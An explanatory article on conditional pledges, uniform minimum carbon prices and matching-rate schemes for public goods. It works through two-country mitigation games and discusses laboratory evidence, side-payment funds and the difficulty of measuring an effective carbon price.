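# Conditional pledges and matching commitments in agreements over shared resources

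## Why a promise that depends on others can change a commons problem

A conditional pledge is a promise to contribute a stated amount if others take specified actions. For example, a government may offer to cut emissions further if its neighbours do the same. American states that join the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact each promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states join. Shops also make conditional pledges when they advertise that they will match any competitor's price. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) points out that price-matching clauses can hold prices at the monopoly level. A conditional pledge that helps the parties cooperate with each other may therefore harm outsiders.

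Game theorists have studied the idea since the 1950s. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by irreversibly committing to a "conditional choice", and Nigel Howard applied conditional commitments to the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1971. Much of the recent work is about climate policy. In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023), Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues argue that the 2015 Paris Agreement is weak partly because most national pledges under it are unconditional, and that the few existing conditions are mostly too vague to matter. Researchers who build AI agents also study this problem, because such agents will often act for particular people whose interests differ.

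### Public goods and free riding

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the usual definition: one person's use leaves no less for anybody else, and nobody can exclude those who did not pay. Street lighting is a public good, and climate change mitigation is a global one. Fish in the open sea meet only the second condition, because a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the others. They are a classic commons, which unrestricted use can deplete.

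Both kinds of good invite free riding, which means enjoying what others provide while contributing little or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which the temptation arises. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member probably loses more by contributing than he gains from his own contribution, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others give. A conditional pledge changes the third condition by making what others give depend on what each member does.

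### A game with two countries

Heitzig and colleagues use a game small enough to solve by hand. Two countries, A and B, each produce output worth 1, and each chooses a mitigation rate *m* between 0 (it cuts nothing) and 1 (it emits nothing). Each country's payoff is

payoff = 1 − 0.3*m*² − 0.18 × (2 − total mitigation)

The middle term is the cost of cutting emissions, which rises at an increasing rate as the cuts deepen. The last term is climate damage. The bracket is the two countries' combined remaining emissions, and each unit does 0.18 of damage to each country, whichever country emitted it.

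Suppose A thinks only of itself. One more unit of mitigation saves it 0.18 in damage and costs it 0.6*m*, the slope of 0.3*m*². The two are equal at *m* = 0.3. Neither depends on B's rate, so A does best at 0.3 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both countries choosing 0.3 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own.

A unit of mitigation saves 0.18 in each country, or 0.36 in total. The best common rate is where the marginal cost, 0.6*m*, equals this total. That gives *m* = 0.6, twice the rate each country would choose if it counted only its own benefit.

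| A's rate | B's rate | A's payoff | B's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 1.442 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.694 | 0.775 | 1.469 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 1.496 |

Moving from the first row to the last is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Both parties would gain from this move, but neither will make it alone.

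The difference between 1.442 and 1.496 looks slight because most of each total is output that the countries would have anyway. If neither cut emissions, the joint payoff would be 1.28. Selfish mitigation adds 0.162 to that and cooperation adds 0.216, a third more. The general formulas of Heitzig and colleagues also imply that with *N* identical countries the ratio of the cooperative gain to the selfish gain is *N*²/(2*N* − 1), as long as no country reaches the ceiling of 1. For ten countries that is more than five to one.

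The game treats a country as a single player that outlives its citizens. On that assumption, *The Free Rider Problem* accepts that climate change is a free rider problem among nations. It denies that climate change is one among individuals, because older and richer people alive today leave most of the burden to the young and to people not yet born, and so would not be better off if their whole generation limited its emissions.

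### A promise without a condition

Suppose A passes a law that fixes its rate at 0.6 whatever B does. B still does best at 0.3, where its payoff is 0.775, because following A up to 0.6 would lower that payoff by 0.027. A's payoff falls from 0.721 to 0.694. The two countries' combined payoff rises from 1.442 to 1.469, but B gets more than the whole increase by free riding on A.

B stays at exactly 0.3 because damage in this game rises in a straight line with emissions. In the real world, Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2017) warn in *Global Carbon Pricing*, emissions elsewhere can rise when one country cuts alone, an effect known as carbon leakage. They also report some evidence from laboratory games that a player who commits first can draw larger contributions from the rest, though the effect is typically small, particularly when the players differ from one another.

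Unconditional commitments are useful in settings where others want to follow once they know what the leader will do. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, mention the large firm that commits to a technical standard and the anchor tenant that signs up for a new development. In the two-country game, B prefers not to follow A even though it knows what A will do.

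### The same promise with a condition

Suppose A instead commits to doing 0.6 if B does 0.6. If B does less, A is free to choose, and it will choose 0.3. B can no longer get 0.775, because that payoff required A to stay at 0.6 while B did only 0.3. It now gets 0.748 if it meets the condition and 0.721 if it does not. Holding back would still save B 0.027 on its own mitigation, but B would lose 0.3 of A's mitigation, which is worth 0.054 to it, so B does 0.6.

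If both countries make this offer, a rate of 0.6 for both is a Nash equilibrium, because if either withdraws, the other's rate falls too. Heitzig and colleagues state the condition as an average rate of 0.6, which is equivalent when two countries each offer 0.6. Costs and damages are unchanged, and neither country is more generous than before.

Dafoe and colleagues argue that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the bare version of this problem in which each of two players either cooperates or defects, a conditional commitment is enough to produce cooperation and an unconditional one is not. They caution that conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct. A party can often make an unconditional commitment simply by doing something hard to reverse, whereas a conditional one has to tie the party to a whole pattern of behaviour. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025),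 a paper on AI agents, objects that conditional schemes require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or even their source code, which may be impractical. This disclosure is less of a worry for a parliament, which publishes its laws anyway.

### Why nothing may happen all the same

Conditional pledges make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. Suppose both countries must submit their pledges at the same time and neither offers anything, so both stay at 0.3. If A alone switches to "0.6 if you do 0.6", B has offered nothing that meets the condition, so A's pledge has no effect and A still gets 0.721. If A alone switches to an unconditional 0.6, it gets only 0.694. Neither country can gain by changing its pledge alone, so mutual inaction (each doing only what it would have done anyway) is also a Nash equilibrium.

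There are many other equilibria in between. Both countries could pledge "0.4 if you do 0.4" and get 0.736 each. They could also agree that A does 0.5 and B does 0.6, which gives A 0.763 and B 0.730. B has reason to resent that deal but would not gain by leaving it. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of public goods problems, every combination of contributions that leaves each party at least as well off as it would be with no pledges can be a Nash equilibrium of the pledging game. However, the bad equilibrium is stable only when parties change their pledges one at a time. If A and B can talk and then change their pledges together, they both gain by leaving it.

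Timing also matters. In the previous example, A's pledge was already law when B chose its rate, so B had a clear reason to choose 0.6. When each party has to guess what the other will submit, inaction remains an equilibrium. A single round of pledges does not remove it, so Oechssler (2026), in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, proposes that parties revise their pledges over many rounds.

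Heitzig and colleagues tested whether parties find the good equilibrium, using these same numbers. Simulated players that followed a simple rule of improving on their last choice soon reached 0.6 each. Agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) ended with a joint payoff of only about 1.47, half of the possible gain. The team suspected that the cause was the learning algorithm, which the organisers of their modelling competition had prescribed. That seems likely enough, but it also means that a sound scheme can fall short because the parties using it are poor at searching for the good equilibrium.

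Carelessly worded promises can also fit many outcomes or none. If both countries promise to match whatever the other does, any shared rate fits, whether 0.3 or 0.6. Kalai and colleagues describe two shops that each vow to undercut the other by $50, which no pair of prices can satisfy. A scheme therefore needs rules for which promises to admit and which outcome to pick when several fit.

### Pledges in advance and tit-for-tat

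"I will if you will" also describes an older remedy that relies on repeated play. LessWrong's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines tit-for-tat as cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Suppose A and B play the two-country game repeatedly in this way, starting at 0.6. If B drops to 0.3, it gains 0.027 in that round. A then copies it, and from the next round on B gets 0.721, which is 0.027 less per round than it had before it dropped. If B values each round at a fixed fraction of the one before, it stays at 0.6 only if that fraction is at least one half. A government that expects to lose the next election may give later rounds less weight than that.

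A conditional pledge works within a single round. B never gets the 0.775, even once, because A contributes only if B does. Kalai and colleagues prove for two-player games that a rich enough set of voluntary commitments can achieve everything that repetition can. One of their illustrations is a divorce in which each spouse may hire a tough lawyer, who always fights, or a flexible one, who settles only with another flexible lawyer. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they settle, even though the divorce happens only once.

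Repetition alone has had mixed results. In the typical laboratory experiment that Cramton and colleagues describe, players contribute something in the first round, see that others gave less, and cut back in later rounds. A conditional pledge instead needs a way to enforce the promise. Oechssler suggests national law for states and, on a smaller scale, contracts or refundable deposits. Without enforcement, B cannot rely on the pledge and must again guess what others will do.

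### Four forms, and what a designer has to settle

Conditional pledges come in several forms. Under a matching rate, a party adds a set amount for each unit of another party's flat contribution, which is the amount that other party gives unconditionally. Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006) compare such rates with promises of fixed quantities. A published schedule, or conditional commitment function, lists the least a party will do for each level of action by the others. A uniform common commitment binds every participant to the same minimum, such as a minimum carbon price, set by the lowest proposal. In the two-country game, proposals of 0.6 and 0.4 would commit both countries to 0.4. In a climate club, countries share a climate commitment and penalise trade with non-members.

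Whichever form a designer prefers, the two-country game leaves out most of the decisions they would face. Both countries in the game pledge the same thing, whereas a designer must first decide what parties should pledge and whether one measure can serve for all of them. The designer must then set the terms of exchange, meaning how much one party should add when another does more, and write them as an offer that fits together with offers drafted elsewhere. Everybody in the game can see *m*, but in practice somebody has to judge whether the trigger, the event or measurement that turns a pledge into an obligation, has occurred. This is harder to judge when the condition is that other people pay money. With more than two parties, the designer must also choose a participation threshold, the number or share that must join before the pledges take effect, and decide what to do about those that stay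 outside and benefit anyway. Finally, the designer needs a way to hold a party to its word once its condition has been met, a problem that Heitzig and colleagues left out of their simulations by assuming full compliance.

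## Choosing what to pledge: one shared measure or separate promises

The Paris Agreement lets each country write its pledge in its own terms. "Price Carbon—I Will If You Will", a 2015 article by the physicist David MacKay and the economists Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft, proposes that countries instead negotiate a single minimum carbon price. Every participating country would have to charge emitters at least that much, on average, for each ton of carbon dioxide. A government could levy a tax or issue a limited number of emission permits that firms trade among themselves (cap-and-trade), and it would keep the revenue either way. The article also appears in the book by Cramton and colleagues.

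In the simplest form of a uniform common commitment, the lowest proposal sets the price for all parties. The alternatives are individual pledges, as in the Paris Agreement, and a joint agreement that sets a different obligation for each party.

### One number for everybody

Cramton and colleagues explain the rule with a game in which ten selfish players have $10 each. A referee doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally, so a player who puts in a dollar gets only 20 cents back. If the referee collects from each player exactly what that player pledged, nobody pledges anything.

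Now suppose the referee collects the amount of the lowest pledge from each player. If the player with the lowest pledge raises it by $1, all ten pay $1 more. The pot grows by $20 after doubling, and that player gets back $2. A player whose pledge is not the lowest pays nothing extra for raising it, and nobody pays more than they pledged. Pledging the full $10 is therefore at least as good as any other pledge, whatever the others do. If all ten do so, each ends up with $20.

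The rule also removes the risk that separate conditional offers fail to match. In the two-country game, suppose A offers "0.6 if you do 0.6" and B offers "0.4 if you do 0.4". Neither country meets the other's condition, so both stay at 0.3, whereas the uniform rule would commit them both to 0.4.

A government that set a carbon price for itself alone would want it low, to limit its own costs. When the price applies to every country, it also has a reason to want a high price, because that makes the others cut their emissions too. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Internalizing the Climate Externality*, calls this effect on each party's incentives a "countervailing force". Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage, spread evenly over ten identical countries. Each country would charge $5 if it acted alone, because that is the damage to itself, but would propose $50 as a common price.

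### Why a price and not a quantity

A common commitment could also be a quantity, such as the same percentage cut for everybody. Governments looked for one before they signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for richer countries. According to Cramton and colleagues, the negotiators suggested at least ten formulas and agreed on none. Each country instead supplied its own figure, ranging from 8% below 1990 levels to 10% above. An equal percentage cut is easy for a country whose economy has shrunk since the base year and hard for one whose economy has grown. Equal emissions per person would have required rich countries to buy permits from poor ones on a scale the rich countries would not accept.

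Weitzman argues that this was no accident. A larger quota is worth money to the country that holds it, so every country bargains for a larger one. Even if governments agreed to negotiate only the world total, they would first have to settle each country's share of it. To set a price, they would bargain once, over one number. He admits that there is "no airtight logic" in favour of this view. His main evidence is the failure of Kyoto, which also lacked any way to enforce its limits.

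A price also protects countries from bad forecasts. If a government accepts a cap and its economy then grows faster than expected, it has to buy permits abroad. Under a price commitment, it would collect more revenue at home. Cramton and colleagues give the example of China, comparing a 1999 American forecast of 7.5 billion tons for 2008 to 2012 with actual emissions of 36.6 billion tons of carbon dioxide. That gap is almost certainly too large, because China was already emitting about 3 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year in the late 1990s. The forecast was probably in tons of carbon, each of which makes 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide. If so, a cap set at the forecast would have left China short of permits for about 9 billion tons, which would still have cost around $270 billion at $30 a ton. The drawback of a price is that nobody knows in advance how far it will reduce emissions.

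### An experiment with four unequal parties

In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested the proposal with 500 people in a Munich laboratory. Participants played in groups of four, and the instructions did not mention climate change. Every unit invested in a group project paid a return to all four members, but the members differed in wealth and in how much they gained. The last column below follows from the payoff formula.

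| Party | Starting amount | Return from each unit anybody invests | Payoff if each party invests 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.4 | 245 |
| B | 120 | 0.4 | 165 |
| C | 100 | 0.8 | 265 |
| D | 80 | 0.6 | 185 |

Each party's return per unit is below 1, so a selfish party invests nothing on its own. But each unit returns 2.2 to the four parties combined, up to a total investment of 300. Beyond that, C and D gain nothing more, so the group does best at 300.

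Each person first decided whether to join the negotiations. Those who joined had three minutes to exchange proposals on screen before committing, and then all four group members invested. Under individual pledges, each negotiator committed only themselves. Under tailored pledges, negotiators proposed lists of who would invest how much, and a list took effect only if every negotiator accepted it. Under the uniform rule, each negotiator proposed a minimum investment for all negotiators, and the lowest proposal became binding. Each person played five rounds under one design, with new partners each round.

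Theory predicts that selfish players will invest nothing under individual pledges but will reach the best possible outcome under the uniform rule if all four join. When A raises the lowest proposal by one unit, it invests one more unit and gets back four times 0.4, or 1.6. A and B want everyone to invest 85, while C and D prefer 75, and four investments of 75 total exactly 300. The uniform rule's weakness is that a player can gain by not joining. If the other three commit to 80 each, D gets 224 by staying out and 185 by joining.

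The results below are percentages. Commitments and investments are given as percentages of the level that is best for the group, averaged over everyone, including those who did not join.

| Setting | Measure | Individual pledges | Tailored pledges | Uniform rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal parties, enforced | Joined | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| | Committed | 40 | 33 | 73 |
| | Invested | 45 | 48 | 83 |
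| Unequal parties, not enforced | Joined | 83 | 89 | 87 |
| | Committed | 65 | 25 | 78 |
| | Invested | 34 | 34 | 52 |
| Identical parties, enforced | Joined | 83 | 74 | 63 |
| | Committed | 37 | 42 | 49 |
| | Invested | 41 | 58 | 57 |

With enforcement, unequal parties invested nearly twice as much under the uniform rule as under either alternative. They also joined about as often as under individual pledges, despite the temptation to stay out. Without enforcement, investments fell under all three approaches, but the uniform rule still produced 52%, significantly more than individual or tailored pledges achieved even with enforcement. Enforcement added 31 points under the uniform rule, 11 under individual pledges and 14 under tailored ones. This pattern fits an analogy from Cramton and colleagues, who say that enforcing speed limits would be useless if drivers chose their own.

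### What made the uniform rule work

With enforcement and unequal parties, the average commitment depended on how many people joined, how often they agreed and how much they agreed to. Under the uniform rule, 82% joined and committed on average to 89% of the best level, which gives the 73% in the table. Under individual pledges, 83% joined but committed to only 48%, which gives 40%. Under tailored pledges, 88% joined, and those who reached an agreement committed to 87%, but only 43% of negotiations reached one, so the average was 33%.

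Tailored negotiations therefore failed mostly because the parties could not agree on any deal. Schmidt and Ockenfels attribute this to the lack of a focal point, an outcome that stands out so clearly that everyone expects the others to choose it. Many lists would have produced the best total, but none gave all four parties equal payoffs, and each negotiator preferred a list on which the others paid more. Lack of time does not seem to have been the reason, since most participants said afterwards that they had not needed more.

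The sessions with identical parties tested this explanation. Each member started with 125 and got a return of 0.55, so an equal split was the obvious deal. The uniform rule's advantage disappeared, with investments of 57% compared with 58% under tailored pledges. Schmidt and Ockenfels conclude that the missing focal point was the main reason for the earlier difference.

The figures only partly support that conclusion. Tailored investments rose by 10 points when the parties became identical, while investments under the uniform rule fell by 26 points as participation dropped to 63%. The supplement to Schmidt and Ockenfels shows that tailored negotiations still failed about half the time, even with an equal split available. Among those who did negotiate, average commitments, calculated by dividing commitments by participation, were about 78% under the uniform rule and 57% under tailored pledges.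 The gap among negotiators narrowed from 52 points to 21.

Part of the remaining gap may come from how each design reached a decision. One veto in a tailored negotiation left everybody free to invest nothing, while one low proposal under the uniform rule still bound everybody to something. Schmidt and Ockenfels did not test a tailored design with a similar fallback, so their results cannot separate the benefit of a single number from that of an agreement that cannot collapse. A designer who has to use tailored pledges could still add a similar fallback.

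Most earlier experiments reviewed by Schmidt and Ockenfels also found that a minimum contribution promotes cooperation, whether the players choose it or an authority imposes it. Some found that a minimum can discourage people who would otherwise have given more. Experiments on whether people will join such schemes voluntarily gave mixed results. Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that the designs might compare differently with more parties.

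### Unequal wealth and side payments

An investment of 75 took 38% of A's starting amount and 94% of D's. D still had good reason to accept, because its payoff rose from 80 to 185. Some real countries are poor and, unlike D, would gain little from the agreement or would gain only after many years. In a chapter of the book by Cramton and colleagues, Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole note that poor people often have to put immediate survival ahead of long-term climate risk.

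In a variant of the two-country game, each unit of emissions still does 0.18 of damage to A but only 0.12 to B. Acting alone, A chooses a rate of 0.3 and B chooses 0.2. Under the uniform rule, A's ideal common rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, so both do 0.4. The rate with the highest joint payoff is 0.5.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone (0.3 and 0.2) | 0.703 | 0.808 | 1.511 |
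| Lowest proposal (0.4 each) | 0.736 | 0.808 | 1.544 |
| Best common rate (0.5 each) | 0.745 | 0.805 | 1.550 |

B gains nothing from the agreement. If the damage to B were any smaller, B would do better to propose only what it would have done anyway, and the agreement would change nothing. A side payment solves the problem. If both do 0.5 and A pays B 0.006, A has 0.739 and B has 0.811, so both are better off than if each did 0.4.

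Cramton and colleagues propose a fund that would make such payments. The carbon price would stay the same everywhere, and differences in wealth and responsibility would affect only what each country pays into the fund or receives from it. Their simplest formula is

payment into the fund = *g* × *X* × *P*

Here *P* is the carbon price, and *X* is the amount by which a country's emissions exceed what its population would emit at the world average per person. The countries negotiate *g*, which sets how generous the fund is. With *g* at 0.1 and a price of $30, a country with excess emissions of 500 million tons would pay $1.5 billion a year. A country with below-average emissions per person would receive money. If the price doubled and its emissions stayed the same, it would receive twice as much, which would give poor countries a reason to support a high price.

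Countries would settle *g* before the price. If *g* were too high, rich countries would propose a low price to limit their payments, and if it were too low, poor countries would do the same to limit the cost of their emissions cuts. Cramton and colleagues would therefore leave the choice of *g* to countries with roughly average emissions, which would pay or receive little.

Weitzman acknowledges that a fund, like quotas, requires a bargain among all the countries, but he expects the sums to be smaller. An example from Cramton and colleagues shows why. If a price of $30 a ton reduces a country's emissions from 1 billion tons to 0.8 billion, it raises $24 billion, but the country keeps that money and loses only what the cuts themselves cost. The cheapest cuts cost almost nothing and the most expensive about $30 a ton, so cutting 0.2 billion tons costs about $3 billion. The fund would have to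 pay the country at most that much. Joseph Stiglitz, another contributor to the book, agrees that such costs are usually small, but he adds that this may not hold for cuts of more than 80%, which the Paris goals eventually require.

The formula also charges countries for their current emissions and ignores their past ones. Stiglitz, who suggests a similar fund, replies that countries with high emissions today mostly had high emissions in the past. That is true of the United States, but the formula would charge fast-growing economies as if they had also emitted heavily in the past.

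### When one member wants very little

The lowest proposal sets the level, so one reluctant party can keep everyone's commitment low. If one of the ten players in the referee's game pledges $0, nobody contributes anything. Some countries might well propose a carbon price of zero, since oil exporters would lose sales under a higher one and some cold countries may not mind getting warmer. Schmidt and Ockenfels accept that, for this reason, a uniform commitment among all 192 countries would "impede any cooperation".

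One remedy is to vote. Weitzman (2014), in *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?*, analysed a majority vote weighted by population. In his model, the winning price is close to the best one if the median benefit per person from emission cuts is close to the average. If five equally populous countries want common prices of $0, $40, $50, $60 and $100, a majority vote would settle on $50 rather than the lowest proposal of $0. But the vote would hold two countries to a price above their own proposals, removing the protection that made generous proposals safe. The vote would also need a world body that can overrule governments. Weitzman imagines a World Climate Assembly for this and calls it a "heroic assumption".

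Cramton and colleagues prefer to leave out the unwilling countries and apply the lowest-proposal rule to the rest. Without the country that wants $0, the other four would agree on $40, and none would have to charge more than it proposed. But it is hard to decide who counts as unwilling. If a low proposal is enough to exclude a country, one that wants to free ride can make a low proposal. Cramton and colleagues recognise that formal selection rules create such incentives and suggest that informal negotiation may work better. The excluded countries would still benefit from everyone else's cuts, and the economist William Nordhaus would use trade penalties to address this problem.

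### Measuring an effective carbon price

In the laboratory, all parties invested in the same unit and could see the amounts. Governments affect the cost of emitting through carbon taxes, permits, fuel duties, subsidies and regulations. Cramton and colleagues define a country's carbon price as its total carbon revenue divided by its total emissions, so a tax of $100 that covers 40% of emissions counts as an average price of $40. They count the market value of free permits as revenue, because a firm that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it.

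However, very different prices on different fuels can produce the same average. That country might tax road fuel heavily and leave coal untouched, while another charges $40 on everything. Both would comply, but the first would give its coal power stations no reason to cut emissions. Cramton and colleagues suggest some limit on how far prices within a country may vary. A government could also return the revenue to emitters in proportion to what they paid, which would cancel the incentive while the official price stayed the same. Ian Parry of the International Monetary Fund, in his chapter of the book, adds that existing energy taxes complicate matters further. A country could introduce a carbon tax and cut its fuel duty by the same amount, leaving the total tax on fuel unchanged.

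Regulation is even harder to compare. Stiglitz asks what should happen if the agreed price is $80 and a country charges $70 but also regulates strictly. He says that, in principle, someone with enough information about supply and demand could estimate how much the country's emissions had fallen and compare that with the effect of an $80 price alone. Gollier and Tirole cite estimates by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that the carbon price implied by various policies in the electricity sector ranges from below zero to €800 a ton.

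Cramton and colleagues avoid the problem for most kinds of regulation by counting only carbon charges towards the commitment, though countries could still regulate as much as they liked. Cramton and colleagues accept that politics may require an exception for renewable energy subsidies in the early years, and they would credit a country with the carbon price that would have achieved the same reduction in emissions. Calculating that price requires the kind of estimate that a simple price was supposed to make unnecessary.

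A common price does not show equal effort, even if it is measured perfectly. Suppose a country would charge $60 a ton anyway to reduce the smoke in its own cities. A common minimum of $50 would not require it to do anything more, while a country with clean air would have to introduce the whole charge for the sake of the climate. Cramton and colleagues argue that a country with $60 of local damage and $50 of global damage per ton should charge $110, but a single minimum cannot make it do so. Gollier and Tirole are the only contributors who prefer international cap-and-trade to a price agreement. Their reasons concern monitoring, since a cap can be checked against a country's emissions, whatever mixture of taxes and rules produced them.

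## Setting a rate at which parties match each other

A common minimum carbon price holds every country to the same level. Under a matching scheme, each country still decides how much to contribute, but it gets more in return because the others add to its contribution.

The economist Joel Guttman proposed the standard version in 1978, for public goods in general. In the first stage, each party announces a matching rate. In the second stage, once the rates are public, each party chooses a flat contribution. It then owes that amount plus its matching rate times the other parties' flat contributions. If A announces a rate of 0.5 and B makes a flat contribution of 0.3, A must contribute 0.15 on top of its own flat contribution.

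### How matching cuts the price of contributing

In the two-country game, one unit of mitigation by A saves A 0.18 in damage. If B matches at a rate of 0.5, the same unit also brings half a unit from B, and A saves 0.27. A's marginal cost is still 0.6*m*, where *m* is now its total mitigation, flat and matching together. A's best total therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.45. The general formula for this game is

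A's mitigation = 0.3 × (1 + B's matching rate)

| Rate announced by both | Flat contribution of each | Added by matching | Total for each | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.721 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.741 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.748 |

Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2009), in *The Efficiency of Voluntary Pollution Abatement when Countries can Commit*, treat matching as a price cut. To add one unit to the world's mitigation, A has to supply only 1/(1 + B's rate) units itself, which is two thirds of a unit at a rate of 0.5 and half a unit at a rate of 1. A rate of 1 is right in this game because A gets half of the benefit from each unit (0.18 out of 0.36), and a country that pays half the cost and gets half the benefit will choose the level of mitigation that is best for both.

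### Why the countries would choose a rate of 1

Nobody has to impose that rate. Suppose both countries have announced 0.5. If A adds a unit to the world's mitigation by raising its own flat contribution, it supplies two thirds of the unit, and B's match supplies the rest. If A gets B to raise its flat contribution instead, A supplies only a third of the unit, as its match. A therefore has reason to raise its rate. If A goes to 0.8, B's mitigation rises from 0.45 to 0.54. A's own total stays at 0.45, because A cuts its flat contribution by as much as its matching obligation grows. A's payoff rises from 0.741 to 0.757.

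B has the same incentive. Boadway and colleagues show that both countries want higher rates until the two rates multiply to 1, when either way of adding a unit takes the same contribution from a country. Identical countries would each set a rate of 1. If both announced 1.2, A could make a flat contribution of 0.66, and B would have to match it with 0.79. B would end up with 0.713, less than it gets with no matching, so it would do better to announce a lower rate.

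Matching also removes a weakness of the simpler pledges, under which mutual inaction was an equilibrium. With matching, A can gain by acting alone. If A announces 0.5 and B announces nothing, A's payoff rises from 0.721 to 0.748.

The countries can still fail to coordinate in the second stage. At matching rates of 1, any two flat contributions that add up to 0.6 produce the same totals, so the countries could give 0.3 each, or A could give 0.6 and B nothing. But they choose at the same time, and if each expects the other to give the full 0.6, both give nothing and there is nothing to match. The theory assumes that each country correctly anticipates the other's choice.

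### When one country benefits more than the other

Suppose each unit of emissions causes 0.24 of damage to A and 0.12 to B. The total damage is still 0.36, so the best outcome is still for each to cut emissions by 0.6, but acting alone A cuts 0.4 and B cuts 0.2. A will act as if it bore the full 0.36 if B matches each unit A cuts with 0.5 of its own, because this raises A's benefit per unit it cuts by half. To give B the same incentive, A must match each unit B cuts with 2 of its own, which triples B's benefit.

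Unfortunately, these two rates also fix the ratio between the parties' total contributions. A owes two units for each flat unit from B, and B owes half a unit for each flat unit from A, so A's total is always twice B's. They cannot both contribute 0.6. If B made a flat contribution of 0.6, A would owe 1.2, which is more than all its emissions.

A would therefore announce a lower rate. Left to themselves, the countries would choose rates of about 1.41 for A and 0.71 for B.

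| Outcome | A's mitigation | B's mitigation | A's payoff | B's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.616 | 0.820 | 1.436 |
| Matching | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.660 | 0.830 | 1.490 |
| 0.6 each, no payment | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.700 | 0.796 | 1.496 |
| Matching and trading | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.628 | 0.868 | 1.496 |

Matching achieves nine tenths of the possible joint gain, and both countries benefit without any payment between them. The uniform rule would have achieved nothing here, because B would have proposed 0.2, which it does anyway. But matching does not make the cuts where they are cheapest. A's last unit of mitigation costs 0.41 and B's costs 0.29, so the two could lower their total cost by shifting some mitigation from A to B.

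Boadway and colleagues add a third stage for this purpose. The rates and flat contributions now determine only how much each country promises. A country may then pay the other to carry out part of its promise, which amounts to trading emission quotas. With trading, the countries do choose rates of 2 and 0.5. A promises 0.8 and B promises 0.4. A then pays B 0.36 per unit, or 0.072, to carry out 0.2 units of A's promise, so both end up doing 0.6.

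The result resembles a scheme that the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl described in 1919, in which each person pays a share of a public good's cost equal to their share of its marginal benefit. A, which suffers two thirds of the damage, promises two thirds of the mitigation.

A does worse with trading (0.628) than with matching alone (0.660), even though the joint payoff is higher. If the countries had to agree on the rules first, A would have reason to oppose the trading stage unless B compensated it. The calculation also assumes that both countries take the quota price as given. Boadway and colleagues assume this to set market power aside, but it is hard to defend with one buyer and one seller. Dijkstra and Nentjes (2020), in *Pareto-Efficient Solutions for Shared Public Good Provision*, argue that countries can influence the price when they decide how much to contribute.

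### An efficient scheme can still leave someone worse off

Both countries gained in that example, but this isn't guaranteed. *Participation Constraints of Matching Mechanisms* (Liu, 2014) gives an example with two people with incomes of 0.75 and 1. Each divides their income between private consumption and a shared good, and their payoff is their own consumption multiplied by the total amount of the shared good.

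| | Poorer person gives | Richer person gives | Poorer person's payoff | Richer person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| Efficient matching | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.328 | 0.438 |

Without matching, the poorer person gives little and relies on the richer one. Efficient matching more than doubles the poorer person's contribution, and the larger supply of the shared good does not make up for the increase, so the poorer person would refuse to join.

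The loss arises because the scheme counts all contributions, including those people would have made anyway. Dijkstra and Nentjes count only what each party contributes beyond its no-agreement level. A party that offers nothing extra then stays where it was, so nobody has to accept a loss. The starting point also affects how the parties share the gains. In the unequal two-country game without trading, counting from 0.4 and 0.2 instead of zero lowers A's payoff from 0.660 to 0.646 and raises B's from 0.830 to 0.839. For two parties with costs and benefits of this kind, Dijkstra and Nentjes prove that the result equals the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two parties' gains.

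The drawback is that somebody has to estimate how much each country would have mitigated without an agreement. Every country has reason to understate that amount, so that more of its mitigation counts as extra.

### What the efficiency results assume

The rates must be binding, because once B has made its flat contribution, A would rather not add its match. At a rate of 1, A's last unit costs it 0.36 and saves it only 0.18. Molina, Akçay and colleagues (2020) note in *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* that if both countries are free to break their word, the announcements are "cheap talk" and the outcome is the same as with no agreement.

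To choose a rate, each party must also predict how the other will respond, which requires knowing the other's costs and benefits at levels of mitigation that nobody has yet tried. Liu therefore recommends starting with small rates, which require information only about conditions close to the present. Liu proves that if both parties already contribute something, some pair of small rates always makes both better off. The two rates must not be too unequal, and in the example with two incomes, neither small rate may be more than twice the other.

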